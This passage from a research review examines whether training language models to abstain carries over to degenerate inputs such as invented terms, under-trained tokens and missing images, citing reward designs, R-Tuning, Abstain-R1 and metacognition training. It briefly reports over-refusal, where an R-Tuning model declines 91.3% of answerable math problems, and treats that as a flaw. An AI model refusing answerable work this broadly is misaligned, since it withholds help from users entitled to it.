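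So a model doesn't have to be trained to abstain, at least on factual questions. Accuracy training sometimes made the model's own confidence signals less useful, especially in Llama, but a probe fitted to the trained model could still identify its doubtful answers about as well as before. A reward that stops a model from expressing doubt therefore doesn't necessarily erase the information behind that doubt, which fits the earlier evidence from models' activations.

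The comparison also weakens one of Wei and colleagues' results. In their experiment, models abstained steadily more as the reward for abstaining rose. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, Llama answered more questions when the reward for abstaining was higher. Removing the extra reward for guessing clearly matters, but finely adjusting the abstention reward may not give developers much control over how often a model abstains.

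### Whether abstention carries over to degenerate input

Most of these tests used ordinary factual questions or math problems. Kalai and colleagues begin their 2026 paper with a question closer to one about an invented term. They asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and each made up a different expansion, such as "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". But the researchers tested the effect of stated penalties only on factual questions, so we don't know whether a penalty would have prevented these made-up answers.

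The original R-Tuning paper comes closest to a direct test. Zhang and colleagues trained base models on ordinary questions and then checked whether they would refuse unanswerable ones, including questions with false premises (FalseQA) and questions about nonexistent concepts (NEC). They concluded that refusal is a general skill that carries over to new tasks.

A model that refuses 91.3% of grade-school math problems, as the R-Tuning model did in Wei and colleagues' tests, would probably refuse most invented terms too, without recognizing that they are invented. They used a different version of the method and different models, so the original models may have been more selective. A convincing test would compare how often a model refuses invented terms with how often it refuses rare real terms that it knows.

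The same question arises for Abstain-R1. On two benchmarks unseen in training, its abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1% and from 82.3% to 91.4%. On the first, it also declined slightly more answerable questions, 16.8%, up from 15.3%, so general caution doesn't explain most of that improvement. On the second, Liang and colleagues report results only for unanswerable questions, so we can't rule out general caution. They also studied only questions with a clear meaning, which excludes most incoherent ones.

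In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that reinforcement learning for abstention mainly teaches models to abstain when the prompt invites it. They tested models on AbstentionBench with an ordinary prompt and one that told the models to abstain when necessary. The table shows abstention recall for the base version of Qwen3 14B and a copy trained on math with SFT and reinforcement learning.

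| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with instruction to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 38.7% | 59.5% |
| After math SFT and reinforcement learning | 45.2% | 49.9% |

Fine-tuning made the model abstain more with the first prompt and less with the second, which is a good reason to use both when comparing base and fine-tuned models.

Li and colleagues' own method adds an earlier stage of training in which the model compares pairs of solutions to math problems and judges which is more trustworthy. The training data contain no refusals, but this stage raised the F1 score for abstention by 5.6 points over the usual math training in a 14-billion-parameter model. The gain is modest, but practice at judging reasoning can apparently carry over to unanswerable questions.

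No published work has tested these methods on under-trained tokens. Their success on factual questions may not carry over, because a model that misreads such a token as a familiar word may have no internal sign that it should abstain. TAPS could also fail, since repeated samples would agree on the wrong word.

Models may need specific training to handle missing images. Ahmed and colleagues found that examples with black images didn't teach a model to reject wrong images, so it would be risky to assume that practice with trivia would teach one to handle missing images.

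The easiest way to fill much of this gap would be to reuse Wei and colleagues' two versions of the same model, one trained with the two-way reward and one with the three-way reward. Researchers could give both versions the same under-trained tokens, invented terms and incoherent questions, with rare words, obscure real terms and odd but sensible questions as controls. If the three-way version abstained more than the two-way version on the degenerate inputs, but not on the controls it could answer, the learned abstention would have carried over to degenerate inputs.
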